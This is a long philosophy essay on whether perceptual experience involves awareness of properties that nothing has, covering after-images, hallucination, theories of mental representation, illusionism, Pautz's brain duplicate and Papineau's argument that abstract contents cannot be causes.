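Most supporters of the view have been willing to accept universals outside space and time, so Gow looks for a difficulty they can't simply accept. She begins by granting that they can explain what is wrong with an ordinary hallucination. Nadia's experience is inaccurate because the green seems to belong to something on her table, and it doesn't. But anyone who stares at a bright red image and then looks at a white wall will see green, and Gow thinks that this green does not seem to belong to the wall or to anything else. Her argument runs as follows:

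1. An experience is accurate if things are as they seem to the person who has it.
2. The green of an after-image seems to belong to nothing and to be nowhere in the person's surroundings.
3. On the uninstantiated property view, she really is aware of a green that nothing around her has.
4. So everything is as it seems, and the experience is accurate.
5. The view appeals to that shade to explain what her experience is like, so she can't be aware of a different shade from the one she seems to be aware of.
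6. So the experience could not have been inaccurate.

The same goes for phosphenes, the swirls of colour people see when they press lightly on their closed eyes, and for the waterfall illusion. After watching a waterfall for a while, people who look at a stationary object experience movement, although nothing they see appears to change place. Dretske described this as awareness of movement that no object has, but Gow argues that on his view the experience wouldn't be an illusion.

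Philosophers accept that some hallucinations are accurate. H. P. Grice imagined a man who hallucinates a clock on a shelf where there happens to be a clock. But the real clock doesn't explain his experience. On the uninstantiated property view, green does explain what a green after-image is like, so Gow thinks the after-image would be accurate in the same full sense as seeing a real clock. People could then be wrong about a table in front of them but not about an after-image, which Gow says "verges on the absurd".

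The conclusion may be less strange than it sounds. Someone who thinks of the number seven can hardly be wrong about which number she is thinking of, and nobody finds this absurd, because she hasn't yet judged anything about seven. A supporter of the view could say the same about after-images. If an experience makes someone aware of green without attributing it to anything, perhaps the experience is neither accurate nor inaccurate, just as the word "green" is neither true nor false. Gow discusses only the replies that after-images are inaccurate and that they are accurate. This third reply gives up the idea that after-images are errors, but that seems a minor loss.

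### How after-images seem

The argument also depends on step 2, which many philosophers reject. In 2000 Tye compared a red after-image on a yellow background to a blood stain on a sheet of clear glass between the viewer and the background. He thought the after-image looks this way even to someone who knows what it is. Ian Phillips holds that after-images seem to be effects of light out in the world. Johnston, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare questions for a philosophy course, wrote that an after-image seems to be "a moving particular". If any of them is right, the experience presents something that isn't there, so it is inaccurate after all.

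Gow answers that an after-image could seem to belong to an object for a moment at most. It moves when the eyes move, fades quickly, never disappears behind anything and doesn't keep a constant size as objects do. We also don't expect people with us to see it. She suspects that Tye and Phillips deny this only because they don't want to say that the colour seems to be in the mind, and she points out that it might seem to be neither in the mind nor on an object.

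This evidence shows that people soon stop *believing* that an after-image is an object, but not how the after-image looks. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, which have arrowheads pointing in different directions, still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Gow herself argued in 2019 that after-images perceptually seem to be out in the world, and that thought makes them seem otherwise. If a specialist can change her mind about this, introspection is an unreliable basis for the argument.

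Step 2 is doubtful for another reason. Suppose Nadia has two after-images of exactly the same green, side by side. There is only one universal for that shade, and it can't be beside itself. She seems to see two green patches, or two instances of the shade. Gow considers a similar case, in which red seems to be above orange. Gow replies that if the red isn't really above the orange, awareness of uninstantiated properties fails to explain the arrangement. But Tye's theory allows for complex properties, such as one that two things have when the first is red, the second is orange and the first is above the second. Awareness of that complex property could explain the arrangement, and the experience would be inaccurate because no two such things are there. Gow's argument is more convincing for a single colour that fills the whole view and seems to be at no particular distance.

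Supporters of the view who answer Gow in this way face another objection. Sethi (2021) points out that a person with a false belief about a thing's colour is not confronted with that colour as a hallucinating person is, and argues that awareness of a universal doesn't explain the difference. The yellow of an after-image seems to be in front of the person, but a universal has no location. Similarly, Byrne and Manzotti (2022), in *Hallucination and Its Objects*, doubt that Johnston has explained why a universal would strike anyone as a yellow notepad. Emphasising that an after-image seems to be a thing in a place therefore helps to answer Gow, but makes it harder to see how a universal could account for the after-image.

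Sethi proposes that an after-image is a real instance of a colour, located in front of the person. This instance belongs to no object and exists only while someone perceives it. Gow finds this more plausible than awareness of uninstantiated properties, though she rejects Sethi's description of how after-images seem. Sethi's view would provide an instance for every colour anyone has experienced, perhaps including primitive redness, so it would remove the need for Platonic universals. But it requires patches of colour in ordinary space that only one person can see.

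### Representing green without being aware of it

Crane accepts that Nadia's hallucination represents green but denies that this relates her to greenness. *Awareness of Properties*, the abstract of a talk by Crane, suggests that Johnston's view may depend on a mistaken idea of awareness as a relation. Someone can look for the fountain of youth even though there is no fountain to be related to, and awareness in a hallucination might be similar. Nadia could then be aware of an apple as well as of green, which fits how things seem to her better than awareness of a universal does.

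So Nadia doesn't have to perceive anything abstract, but the content of her experience may still be abstract. Crane allows that an experience might involve a relation to a proposition, as long as the proposition isn't taken to be what the person sees. If that proposition has greenness as a part, an experience of primitive redness will still need a property without instances. If it doesn't, Crane has to say what makes an experience represent green rather than red, and he faces the same questions about structure as defenders of the Aspect View.

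Schellenberg answers that the difference lies in what the perceiver does. When Nadia sees a green apple, she uses concepts, or simpler perceptual equivalents of concepts, to pick out the apple and its colour. When she hallucinates one, she uses the same concepts, but they pick out nothing. What the experience is like for her consists in using these concepts, so a green hallucination differs from a red one because she uses a different concept. Schellenberg presents this view as a way to keep Aristotelian universals. The view also explains why a hallucination is defective, since these concepts have their role because of what they do in perception.

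On Schellenberg's theory, the content of a hallucination has a gap where the object should be. Byrne and Manzotti doubt that such a content can be false. She has argued that it is inaccurate because it fails to make an accurate claim about the surroundings. They reply that a tomato also fails to make an accurate claim, but it isn't false. This is a problem for her account of error, but it leaves her account of how hallucinations feel largely unaffected. Primitive redness is a harder problem for her, because if nothing has ever been red in that sense, no one has ever used a concept to pick out an instance of it. She therefore can't explain the hallucination by a concept that normally picks out instances, and would have to deny that we experience any such quality.

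### Apples in other worlds

Averill and Gottlieb object that a hallucinated apple seems to be *this* apple, not just some apple. They argue that a complex of universals can't explain this, even if it includes a place and a time. On their theory, every visual experience represents a scene in a possible world. Suppose a museum has painted a hole on a wall, with a garden beyond it, and the painting fools a visitor. Her experience represents a particular garden in a world where the wall has a hole. It is accurate about that world but not about ours.

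Nadia's apple is similarly on a table in another world. Other worlds also contain supersaturated red things and, if no actual surface has any colour, primitively red tomatoes. Every colour that anyone experiences therefore has an instance, though perhaps not in the actual world. The theory also easily accounts for after-images of supersaturated red, which, according to Averill and Gottlieb, seem to be objects floating in front of the viewer. Such experiences are inaccurate about the actual world because it contains no such objects.

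What this view commits us to depends on what possible worlds are. If an experience can represent a particular apple only if that apple exists, Averill and Gottlieb may have to accept David Lewis's theory that other worlds are as real and concrete as ours. They argue that this is no worse than accepting Platonic universals. The alternative is to treat talk of other worlds as a way of describing what an experience represents, and to deny that representing is a relation. That is close to Crane's position, and it doesn't settle what content is either.

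Byrne and Manzotti look for the objects of hallucination in the actual world, often in the person's past. Someone who hallucinates a flying pig might be aware of a pig and a parrot's wings that she saw on different occasions and that now appear as one thing. As evidence, they note that most hallucinations are of ordinary things. The philosopher H. H. Price took mescaline and saw a pile of very large dead leaves, and eighteenth-century people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, which causes vivid visual hallucinations, saw coaches and horses but never cars. On this account, the green of Nadia's apple could be the green of apples she has seen, and no universal would need to exist without instances. The theory has more trouble with Hurvich's recipe, which produces a colour that nobody could remember from an earlier object.

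### Hallucinations that present nothing

In *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities*, Alford-Duguid denies that someone who hallucinates a brown desk is aware of any object or colour. He argues that people see brown by seeing something brown, such as a desk's paint. She sees no paint, so she plausibly sees no brown either. He calls this the Null View and limits it to hallucinations that have the same immediate causes in the body as ordinary seeing and that the person can't tell apart from it.

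If Mary* isn't aware of any colours, we need to explain what she learns. Alford-Duguid answers that she learns what colours *could* be like. On this view, she can't tell her hallucination apart from a possible case of seeing red, orange and green things, and this is enough to teach her how such colours could resemble each other. If this works, Tye's argument fails, because she can gain the knowledge without awareness of the colours. But the Null View leaves open why her hallucination is indistinguishable from seeing red and not from seeing blue, since it is a claim only about what hallucinations lack.

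It also doesn't address the two hardest cases. Alford-Duguid excludes after-images, so the Null View doesn't explain the colour that Hurvich's recipe produces. If ripe tomatoes seem to have a redness that no surface has, the problem still arises when Nadia has recovered and is looking at a real tomato.

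## How a physical state could represent a property that nothing has

When Nadia looks at a tomato, something about her brain makes her experience red rather than green. If redness is a property of the tomato's skin, the explanation may lie in how the skin reflects light and how that light affects her eyes. If no surface has the redness she seems to see, that redness plays no part in causing her brain state, and it is unclear what could connect the two.

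Platonic universals would give Nadia's state something to represent, but they wouldn't explain why it represents redness and not some other universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representation, naturalists have to find a natural relation that links a mental representation to the right abstract object, but they don't have to explain abstract objects in scientific terms. Philosophers who reject universals have a similar task, since they also think Nadia's state represents red and not green.

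### Too many causes, or none

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The best-known difficulty is that a state has too many causes. Suppose horses reliably cause a certain state in Nadia, but so do cows on dark nights and zebras in the mist. On the simple theory, the state represents something like *horse, or cow on a dark night, or zebra in the mist*, so Nadia makes no mistake when a cow causes it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

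A property that nothing has raises the opposite difficulty. It causes nothing, because properties have effects only through the things that have them. The difficulty remains if we replace causes with correlations, as Dretske did when he applied information theory to the mind. A state carries information about horses if it makes the presence of a horse more likely, that is, if P(horse | state) > P(horse). But if there are no unicorns, P(unicorn | state) and P(unicorn) are both zero, so no state carries information about unicorns in this sense.

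The two difficulties also make each other worse. Picture books cause Nadia to think of unicorns, and so do white ponies in pointed party hats. If her thought represents its causes, it represents picture books and ponies. With thoughts of horses, a theory can try to separate the good cases, in which a horse causes the thought, from the rest. Thoughts of unicorns include no such good cases, because no unicorn has ever caused one.

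### A horse with a horn

Nadia can represent unicorns without any contact with them if she can combine representations of other things. If she has inner words for horses, horns and foreheads, she can combine them to represent a horse with a horn on its forehead. The content of this complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and on how they are arranged, since the same parts could also represent a horn with a horse on it. The representation should also specify that the horn grows there, because a pony with a horn glued to its head is not a unicorn. This adds no new difficulty, since plenty of animals grow horns.

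We still need a theory to explain how the parts get their contents, but any theory that works for horses and horns now works for unicorns too. This explanation assumes that mental representations have parts with their own contents. Many connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple connected units, deny this. They would need another explanation of how a network's response to unicorns depends on what it has learned about horses.

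Primitive redness has no parts to combine. Nadia can describe it as the quality that ripe tomatoes seem to have, and every word in that description applies to something. But the description picks out primitive redness only if tomatoes already seem to someone to have it, which requires an experience that represents it. A person blind from birth could use the same description without ever having had such an experience. Composition may therefore explain how people think about a colour that nothing has, but not how anyone could experience it.

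### What would cause the state

In Jerry Fodor's theory, what a state represents depends on what *would* cause it, even if nothing of that kind ever has. What would cause it depends on laws connecting one property with another, and such laws can cover cases that never arise. A kitchen scale would read 4.137 kg under a load of that mass, even if nobody ever puts one on it. Similarly, a unicorn standing in Nadia's garden in good light would cause her to think of unicorns.

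Ponies in party hats would also cause Nadia's thought, but Fodor argues that they would do so only because unicorns would. If unicorns would not cause the thought, neither would ponies in hats. If Nadia learned to tell the two apart, however, a unicorn would still cause it. Fodor concludes from this asymmetry that the thought represents unicorns. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, objects that Fodor never explained where the asymmetry comes from. Ponies in hats may cause the thought because it is already about unicorns, in which case the asymmetry can't explain why it is about them.

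Fodor's theory has more trouble with primitive redness than with unicorns. A unicorn would reflect light much as a horse does, so we know roughly how it would affect Nadia's eyes. But if a tomato had primitive redness in addition to its ordinary physical properties, known laws give us no reason to think it would affect her eyes differently. We can imagine a world with other laws in which primitive redness causes her current state. But we can just as easily imagine one in which primitive greenness causes it, and nothing in her brain makes the first world more relevant than the second.

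### What the state is for

Other theories appeal to the function of a state. Dretske holds that an experience represents what it evolved to indicate. A stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating fuel, so a theory of this kind allows for mistakes. Ruth Millikan looks instead at how other systems use a representation. Shea illustrates this approach, called teleosemantics, with the honeybee's dance. Each dance pattern sends other bees to a particular place. In the past, those flights helped hives survive when there was nectar at that place, so the dance represents nectar there.

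Theories of this sort explain well how a brain state can represent a property that is merely missing from the scene. When Nadia hallucinates a green apple, her brain is in a state that green things would cause under normal conditions. The state therefore represents green, even though nothing on her table is green.

Pitt objected in 2017 that such theories still can't explain what hallucinating is like. If the blue of an experience belongs to the sky and not to the experience, then without a sky there is "no place to put the property". Gottlieb and Rezaei, in *When Nothing Looks Blue*, defend the theory of Dretske and Tye against this objection. On that theory, what it is like to experience a blue ball is itself a complex property:

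λx(x is blue ∧ x is round)

Being both blue and round is a complex property. An experience has this property as its phenomenal character by representing it, much as the word "blue" stands for a colour without being that colour. So even when there is a ball, it makes no difference to what the experience is like. It can seem to Nadia as if something is blue without there being a thing that seems blue to her, just as it can rain without there being a thing that rains. A hallucinated ball also seems to be one particular ball, which Gottlieb and Rezaei explain by borrowing Johnston's idea that the complex property includes a location and a time.

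This is a good answer to Pitt, because it shows that he assumes an object the theory does not need. But the answer assumes that the experience represents blue, which is reasonable if some things are blue, because they could have given the state its function. Gottlieb and Rezaei leave open whether anyone can be aware of an uninstantiated complex.

If nothing has ever been primitively red, no ancestor of Nadia's survived by detecting primitive redness. Her ancestors may have benefited from an experience that falsely presented fruit as having it, because the experience led them to ripe fruit. But on a teleosemantic theory, what explains the benefit is what the state represents, and here that is ripeness, or the way ripe skins reflect light. The theory thus gives her state a content that many things have. That suits Tye, but anyone who believes that we experience a redness no surface has must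 look for another theory. (Unicorns never helped anyone's ancestors either, but horses and horned animals may well have affected their survival.)

### Matching a structure

A map represents a town partly because the distances between its symbols correspond to distances between places. Some cells in a rat's brain similarly register where the animal is, and the relations among them may help it find its way. This kind of correspondence is possible even when the thing represented does not exist, since a plan can match a town that nobody ever builds.

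Research on colour makes the idea attractive. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz points out that blue looks more like purple than like green. Patterns of activity in V4, a visual area of the brain, show the same order of similarity, but the ways in which blue, purple and green surfaces reflect light do not. When Brouwer and Heeger arranged such patterns of activity by similarity, the patterns formed a ring like the circle of hues. The brain's patterns thus match colours as we experience them better than they match the physical properties of surfaces.

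However, a match in structure is not enough to determine what a pattern represents. Suppose four hues form a ring, in the order red, yellow, green and blue, and four brain patterns form another, in the order P1 to P4. A match must pair neighbouring patterns with neighbouring hues. P1 can go with any of the four hues and P2 with either neighbour of that hue, which leaves only one way to place the other two patterns. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 matches. P1 represents red in two of them and green in two others.

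The real space of colours is less symmetrical than this ring, so perhaps only one match would preserve all of its structure. But the patterns would still match anything else with the same structure. The four patterns fit the hours 3, 6, 9 and 12 on a clock face as well as they fit the hues. Shea notes that some match or other is very easy to find, as with propositions used as labels. We can add that the rat uses its cells to get around real places, but we can't add anything similar for colours that nothing has.

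Shea suspects that no single theory covers every kind of representation, because different cases support different theories. A defender of primitive colours could accept this and say that colour experiences get their contents in some other way. But that only restates the problem unless someone can explain what that way is.

### Whether illusionists can explain the illusion

The problem is especially pressing for illusionists about consciousness. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) describes illusionism as the denial of the phenomenal properties traditionally thought to make experience conscious. On this view, the brain represents a pain as having a private, painful quality that the pain lacks. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Clark, Frankish compares such properties to ghosts, which are real only in the sense that people have beliefs about them.

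Robinson (2023), in *Dis-Illusioning Experiences*, argues that illusionists can't explain how the brain represents properties that nothing in our world has. Derk Pereboom, in defending illusionism, had quoted Sydney Shoemaker's remark that it is mysterious how we could do this. Robinson finds Pereboom's response inadequate and sees the same gap in papers by Frankish and François Kammerer. Illusionists could say that representing such properties is a basic relation, unlike any other. But most of them accept illusionism because they are physicalists, and Robinson argues that positing such a relation means abandoning physicalism.

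People can form the idea of a ghost by combining ideas such as being dead and being transparent, much as they form the idea of a unicorn. Perhaps the brain similarly represents its states as having qualities that are private, indescribable and not physical. But this description fits the feel of a pain and the look of red equally well, so it doesn't explain why the two seem different.

An illusionist could explain the difference with a quality space, which orders qualities by similarity. The look of red would then be the indescribable quality that is close to orange and far from green. Robinson argues that this only brings back the basic relation in a subtler form. As the example of the four patterns helps to show, the order of the brain states is a physical fact, but something still has to make a place in that order stand for one quality and not another.

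His argument is convincing against illusionists who think that experience represents a specific quality that nothing has. Other illusionists could say that the brain represents only that there is *some* indescribable quality, more like this one than like that one. That content can be composed from general ideas alone. Illusionists who take this view have to deny that red even seems to have a specific character beyond its place in the order of similarity. Many people will find that hard to believe, though illusionists already deny other things that seem obvious.

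### A brain on its own

Pautz also arrives at a basic relation of representing, but his argument doesn't depend on properties that nothing has. He imagines an exact duplicate of part of someone's brain, which forms by chance and has no eyes, body or history. For five minutes it happens to be in the same state as Nadia's brain when she looks at a tomato. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state of the brain fixes what an experience is like, so the duplicate has an experience just like Nadia's.
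2. No one could have that experience without its being an experience of something round, and it matches the world only if something there is round.
3. So the duplicate's experience represents roundness.
4. The duplicate has no physical relation to roundness that could amount to representing it.
5. So representing, at least in experience, is not a physical relation.

Pautz supposes that the duplicate's world contains round things, but that the duplicate cannot reach them. Even philosophers who reject uninstantiated properties must then explain how the duplicate represents roundness.

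One might defend step 4 by looking for a physical relation in how the duplicate's state would respond if it had eyes, but that response depends on how the state is connected. Connected in the usual way, it would respond to round things, but with different connections it would respond to triangles or to the contents of a computer's memory. The duplicate has no history that makes one connection the right one. Its behaviour doesn't help either, since, as Pautz remarks, "it will just sit there" if someone throws a tomato at it.

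A last resort is to define representation with a long list that pairs one neural state with roundness, another with squareness, and so on. Pautz objects that other possible creatures could represent properties missing from the list. Also, many lists would match for humans but differ for aliens. Our use of the word "represents" would not determine which list is correct, so there might be no fact about whether an alien was aware of shapes or of something quite different.

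Pautz adds that if no object has the colours we experience, we can reject theories like Tye's without the imaginary brain, because ordinary brains don't track those colours either. With roundness, the argument depends on step 1, which Dretske and Tye deny. They hold that the duplicate has no experience at all. Pautz's evidence for step 1 is the match between brain patterns and experience, which researchers have found for smell and taste as well as colour. This match is good evidence that the brain shapes how colours and smells appear to us. But he extends the conclusion to shapes mainly because a uniform theory is simpler, and no experiment has tested a brain that never had a body.

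Pautz concludes that representing is a basic relation but that brain states "ground" it. An apple's being red grounds its being coloured, because being red is enough to make it coloured. Likewise, the duplicate's neural state would be enough to make it represent roundness, although representing roundness is not the same as being in that state. In earlier work, Pautz compared a similar view to G. E. Moore's belief that goodness is basic yet depends entirely on natural facts.

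Stephen Schiffer, whom Pautz cites in support, asked what physical relation could link the word "immaterial" to the property of being immaterial, which nothing has if physicalists are right. The example is weaker than it looks, because we can form the idea by combining "not" and "material". Primitive redness would be a better example.

If physicalism requires only that physical facts ground all other facts, illusionists could accept Pautz's relation and remain physicalists, despite Robinson's objection. But they would be replacing mysterious qualities in the world with a mysterious relation to those qualities.

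Papineau grants that Pautz's position is coherent but calls it "explanatorily empty" and its basic relation "a kind of magic". The duplicate's neural state has nothing to do with roundness, yet on Pautz's view it represents roundness and not squareness. Papineau would rather give up step 2. He thinks the duplicate would feel just as Nadia does but that its states would represent nothing.

Pautz (2023) replies in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* that step 2 is more certain than the strict form of physicalism that rules out a basic relation. Nobody could define the Japanese flag without mentioning a round shape, and he thinks the same is true of the experience of seeing an orange. He also asks why step 2 seems so obvious if it is false. Some of Papineau's remarks suggest that people confuse what causes an experience with what it consists in. Pautz answers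 that if objects of various shapes caused headaches, nobody would think those shapes were part of what a headache is.

The headache example shows that something about vision needs explaining, but not that the explanation must be a basic relation. Papineau can appeal instead to the quasi-objects he finds within experience, which move independently of the perceiver. Whether Pautz's relation is empty depends on whether general principles govern it. Pautz suggests that there may be some, and the ring of patterns in V4 hints at the principle that similar patterns represent similar colours. That principle could roughly predict which colour a new pattern would present, given the others. It would not explain why the ring represents colours at all, which Papineau could fairly say was the original question.

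Papineau doesn't have to answer this question, because he denies that anyone's experience represents a redness that surfaces lack. He is willing to identify colours with physical properties of objects, such as the ways they reflect light. On his view, Nadia's experience represents a property that the tomato has.

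## Whether an abstract content could have effects

Nadia sees an orange on the table and reaches for it. The orange causes her experience, and the experience leads her to move her arm. Papineau thinks this everyday observation is enough to refute representationalism.

### The argument

Papineau states the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. When someone has a conscious sensory property, such as visually experiencing a yellow ball, this is a concrete fact with causes and effects.
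2. When someone has a representational property, such as representing that there is a yellow ball, this is an abstract fact, which can't be a cause or an effect.
3. So conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

The conclusion follows, because the same fact can't both have effects and lack them. Few representationalists would want to reject the first premise, because they would then have to say that feeling a pain never makes anyone do anything. So the dispute is mainly about the second premise.

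*Papineau on Sensory Experience* (Byrne 2023) quotes Papineau as saying that a concrete fact consists of one or more things in space and time having a property or standing in a relation. A ball's being yellow or being on a table is a concrete fact. But if Nadia is related to yellowness itself, with nothing yellow nearby, yellowness has no location, so on this account her relation to it isn't a concrete fact. Papineau extends the argument to the view that identifies how an experience feels with its accuracy conditions, which are how the world would have to be for the experience to be accurate. He says that having such conditions is a relation to a possible situation that may not be actual. The argument therefore applies to Nadia's experience of a real orange as well as to hallucinations.

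If the argument works, a similar one applies to beliefs. Nadia's believing that there is beer in the fridge would be an abstract fact, and only the neural state that carries the belief would cause her to go to the kitchen. But the argument doesn't show that brain states lack content. Papineau accepts that experiences represent things in people's surroundings, though he thinks they do so only because of how the two are correlated. The argument also doesn't show that contents are abstract, since its second premise assumes that representing is a relation to something abstract. Mendelovici, who thinks that contents are aspects of the mind, can agree that such a relation would have no effects and still hold that contents have effects.

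Papineau also objects that experience is "here-and-now", whereas a relation to yellowness extends to wherever yellowness is. Byrne treats this as a separate argument and replies that the realm of abstract properties isn't literally a distant place. Someone's awareness of yellowness need not depend on any yellow thing elsewhere, so it could be entirely a matter of what is going on in her. Papineau answers that he did not intend the objection as a separate argument and that his case rests on causation.

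### A lift alarm and an aunt

Pautz grants that an abstract object such as roundness has no effects. But Papineau needs the stronger claim that Nadia's *representing* roundness has none. Her representing is a state she is in, and Pautz sees no reason to think this state lacks effects merely because it relates her to an object that has none.

He also argues that an abstract content could have effects. In the 1990s, many philosophers worried that no large-scale property causes anything, because physical properties are already enough to cause every effect. A standard answer is that a property can be a cause if it is grounded in physical properties and passes a suitable test. A property passes a counterfactual test if the effect would not have happened without it. It passes a proportionality test if it is specific enough to bring about the effect, but no more specific than necessary.

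Suppose the alarm in a lift sounds whenever the load is over 600 kg, and it is sounding now because the people inside weigh 643 kg:

| Property of the load | Does the alarm always sound when the load has it? | Is the alarm always silent when the load lacks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 kg | no | yes |
| Over 600 kg | yes | yes |
| Exactly 643 kg | yes | no |

Being over 600 kg is proportional to the alarm, unlike being over 500 kg or being exactly 643 kg. A load of 550 kg is over 500 kg but doesn't set off the alarm, and a load of 650 kg sets it off without being exactly 643 kg.

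On Pautz's view, Nadia's neural state grounds her representing something round. Suppose several slightly different neural states would each make her represent a round orange and lead her to cup her hand in the same way. Her representing a round orange would then be like the load's being over 600 kg, and her exact neural state like its being exactly 643 kg. By the proportionality test, her representing a round orange would be a cause of the hand movement.

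Papineau has no objection to such tests in general, but he says they produce nonsense when we apply them to the wrong properties. For example, when Nadia's only sibling has his first child, he becomes a father and she becomes an aunt. If she had not become an aunt, he would not have become a father, so her becoming an aunt passes a simple counterfactual test for causing his fatherhood, though it obviously didn't cause it. Papineau thinks these tests are likewise unsuitable for relations to abstract objects, apart from instantiation.

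Pautz asks what supports this restriction. Papineau answers that he infers it from science, not intuition, because none of the other causes that scientists have found are relations of this kind. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Psychologists explain what people do by what they see and believe, and these explanations fit Papineau's generalisation only if they are really about vehicles. The aunt example doesn't help him much either. Her becoming an aunt can't cause him to become a father because it isn't a separate event from his having a child, but Nadia's representing an orange and her arm's moving are separate events.

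Pautz also doubts that representing involves anything abstract. Nominalists, who deny that there are abstract objects, say that a plate can be round without roundness existing as a further thing. Pautz is open to saying something similar about representing. On this view, "Nadia represents that something is round" would describe her without relating her to a property or proposition, and the description could not be analysed further. Papineau's second premise would then be false.

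Papineau finds it hard to see how a state could represent anything without determining a truth condition, a proposition or something similar. To explain how the words "that something is round" combine into a meaningful whole, he thinks, we must say what such phrases refer to. Donald Davidson tried to explain meaning without propositions or properties, but his project ran into technical problems. Even if it had succeeded, Papineau says, Davidson would still have had to explain what gives a state its meaning. Davidson's answer was roughly that the right interpretation is the one that best helps us understand what a person says and does. Papineau thinks this would make representing too messy a property to have the causes and effects of an experience.

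That last objection has nothing to do with abstract objects, and it is not very strong. Being a traffic jam is also a messy property, but traffic jams make people late. Pautz's nominalism has a different limitation. It avoids the question of how something abstract could matter by denying that anything is abstract, so it can't help anyone who believes in abstract contents.

### Three explosions

Byrne replies with an example in which a number seems to matter to what happens. Suppose the people in a village hear three bangs. Perhaps the number of explosions was three, or there was a single explosion that echoed. The first explanation relates the explosions to the number three, but it still seems to be causal. Byrne asks why Nadia's relation to yellowness should be different.

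Papineau answers that the relation to the number explains nothing. The cause is a fact that we can state without mentioning numbers. There was an explosion, and another, and another. They were all different from each other, and every explosion was one of them. In logical notation, with E for "is an explosion", the fact is:

∃x∃y∃z(Ex ∧ Ey ∧ Ez ∧ x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z ∧ ∀w(Ew → (w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z)))

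Papineau relies here on Hartry Field's book *Science without Numbers*. Field argued that if physicists explain something by an object's relation to a number, such as a rod's length in metres, it should be possible to replace the explanation with one about the rod's length itself. Two planks span a gap because they are long enough, whatever numbers we assign to their lengths. Field also doubts that numbers exist, but Papineau doesn't need to agree, because numbers may exist outside space and time and be useful for modelling the physical world without causing anything in it. Papineau admits that it isn't always obvious how to remove the numbers from an explanation, but he says most philosophers of mathematics and physics see this as an interesting challenge rather than a reason to think that numbers are causes.

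The restatement works for the explosions because the versions with and without the number are true in exactly the same circumstances. Papineau has no such restatement for content. The obvious replacement for "Nadia represents an orange" is a description of her neural state. But he holds that the same state could have represented something else or nothing at all, so describing the state does not say what she represents. He can accept this, since he thinks that what she represents never caused anything. But then the example of the explosions gives little support to his second premise. It shows that we can leave out an abstract object when there is a concrete equivalent, and content does not have one.

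Byrne adds that attempts to choose between theories using a general principle about causation almost always fail, because it is unclear either whether the principle rules out any of the theories or whether the principle is true.

### Being cold and representing cold

The defender of abstract contents in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue also compares representation with instantiation to explain how contents could have effects. For a Platonist, the concrete world consists of things instantiating universals, and a bottle's being cold makes mist form on the glass. If instantiating a universal can be part of a concrete state that has effects, perhaps representing one can be too.

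Papineau's argument exempts instantiation, so he needs a reason to treat it differently from representation. One reason might be that a bottle that instantiates coldness is cold, whereas Nadia doesn't become cold by representing coldness. But she does have the property of representing coldness, and she is in space and time. Papineau defines a concrete fact as a thing in space and time having a property, so her representing coldness appears to be concrete by his own definition.

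He could make the definition stricter to exclude properties like the bottle's being such that seven is prime, which presumably makes no difference to anything. But it isn't clear that a stricter definition would also exclude Nadia's property of representing coldness. Everything is such that seven is prime all the time, whereas Nadia represents coldness only at some times, and whether she does may depend on what is happening in her brain.

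The critic in the dialogue objects that even if instantiation is a relation, it may be the only one through which abstract things can make a difference to concrete ones. The objection raises a reasonable doubt about whether representing is such a relation. But Papineau's second premise is the stronger claim that a relation to something abstract can't have effects unless it is instantiation, and anyone who accepts Platonic universals has some reason to doubt that.

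### Explaining without causing

Even if content causes nothing, mentioning it may help to explain what people do. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an account of how this is possible, called program explanation. The name comes from computer programs, which ensure that a machine does certain things even though its circuits physically cause them.

Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, defines programming for an effect in terms of realisers, the lower-level states that a higher-level property can consist in. A property programs for an effect if its actual realiser brings the effect about and any other possible realiser would have done so too. A property that programs for an effect also makes a difference to it if the property's absence programs for the effect's absence. For example, many combinations of people could make up the load in a lift whose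 alarm sounds when the load is over 600 kg. Being over 600 kg programs for the alarm and makes a difference to it. Being exactly 643 kg programs for the alarm but doesn't make a difference to it, since a slightly different load could also set it off.

Suppose that Nadia wants a beer, and that any neural state that could realise her belief about the fridge would send her to the kitchen. Her belief then programs for her trip to the kitchen. Her brother can explain the trip by her belief without knowing which neurons fired. We can also learn from his explanation, but not from a list of those neurons, that she would have gone even if the details in her brain had been different.

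Pettit regards this as a simple answer to a problem raised by Jaegwon Kim. If physical states are already sufficient causes of behaviour, there seems to be nothing left for mental properties to cause. A critic can reply that Pettit has conceded the point, since a property that only guarantees that something else will cause the behaviour does not cause it itself. The reply is fair if we want content to be one of the causes. But people who say that content matters may mean only that what someone does depends systematically on what she thinks. Program explanation can account for that even if contents are abstract.

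It doesn't follow that content makes a difference in Pettit's sense. On theories that fix content by a state's history, a chance duplicate of Nadia would have her neural states without their contents, yet would still get up and walk to the kitchen. So the absence of the content doesn't guarantee that the walk won't happen. As with Stich's argument, the difficulty comes from what fixes content.

### A thermostat

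O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, tries to solve that difficulty. He presents it as a conflict between three widely accepted claims:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of what they represent.
2. The brain's intrinsic properties don't determine what mental states represent.
3. The brain causes behaviour because of its intrinsic properties.

Koch points out in *Does Resemblance Really Matter?* that these claims are not strictly inconsistent, because they might describe the same behaviour at two levels. They conflict only if we add that mental causes must reduce to physical ones. Many physicalists accept something like this, so they still face the conflict.

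O'Brien borrows from Charles Sanders Peirce the idea that representation involves an object, a vehicle and an effect on whoever uses the vehicle. For a mental state, O'Brien says, the effect is a change in how a creature is disposed to behave towards the object. A theory of content therefore has to explain how the relation between vehicle and object enables the creature to respond to that object.

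O'Brien applies this to one of Dretske's examples, a thermostat containing a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The temperature causes the bending, and the amount of bending also corresponds to the temperature in an orderly way. O'Brien asks which of these relations explains how the thermostat controls the furnace. The furnace would still come on at the right times if the strip's shape corresponded to the temperature without the temperature causing it, but not if the temperature affected the strip without changing its shape. He concludes that the correspondence explains how the thermostat controls the furnace.

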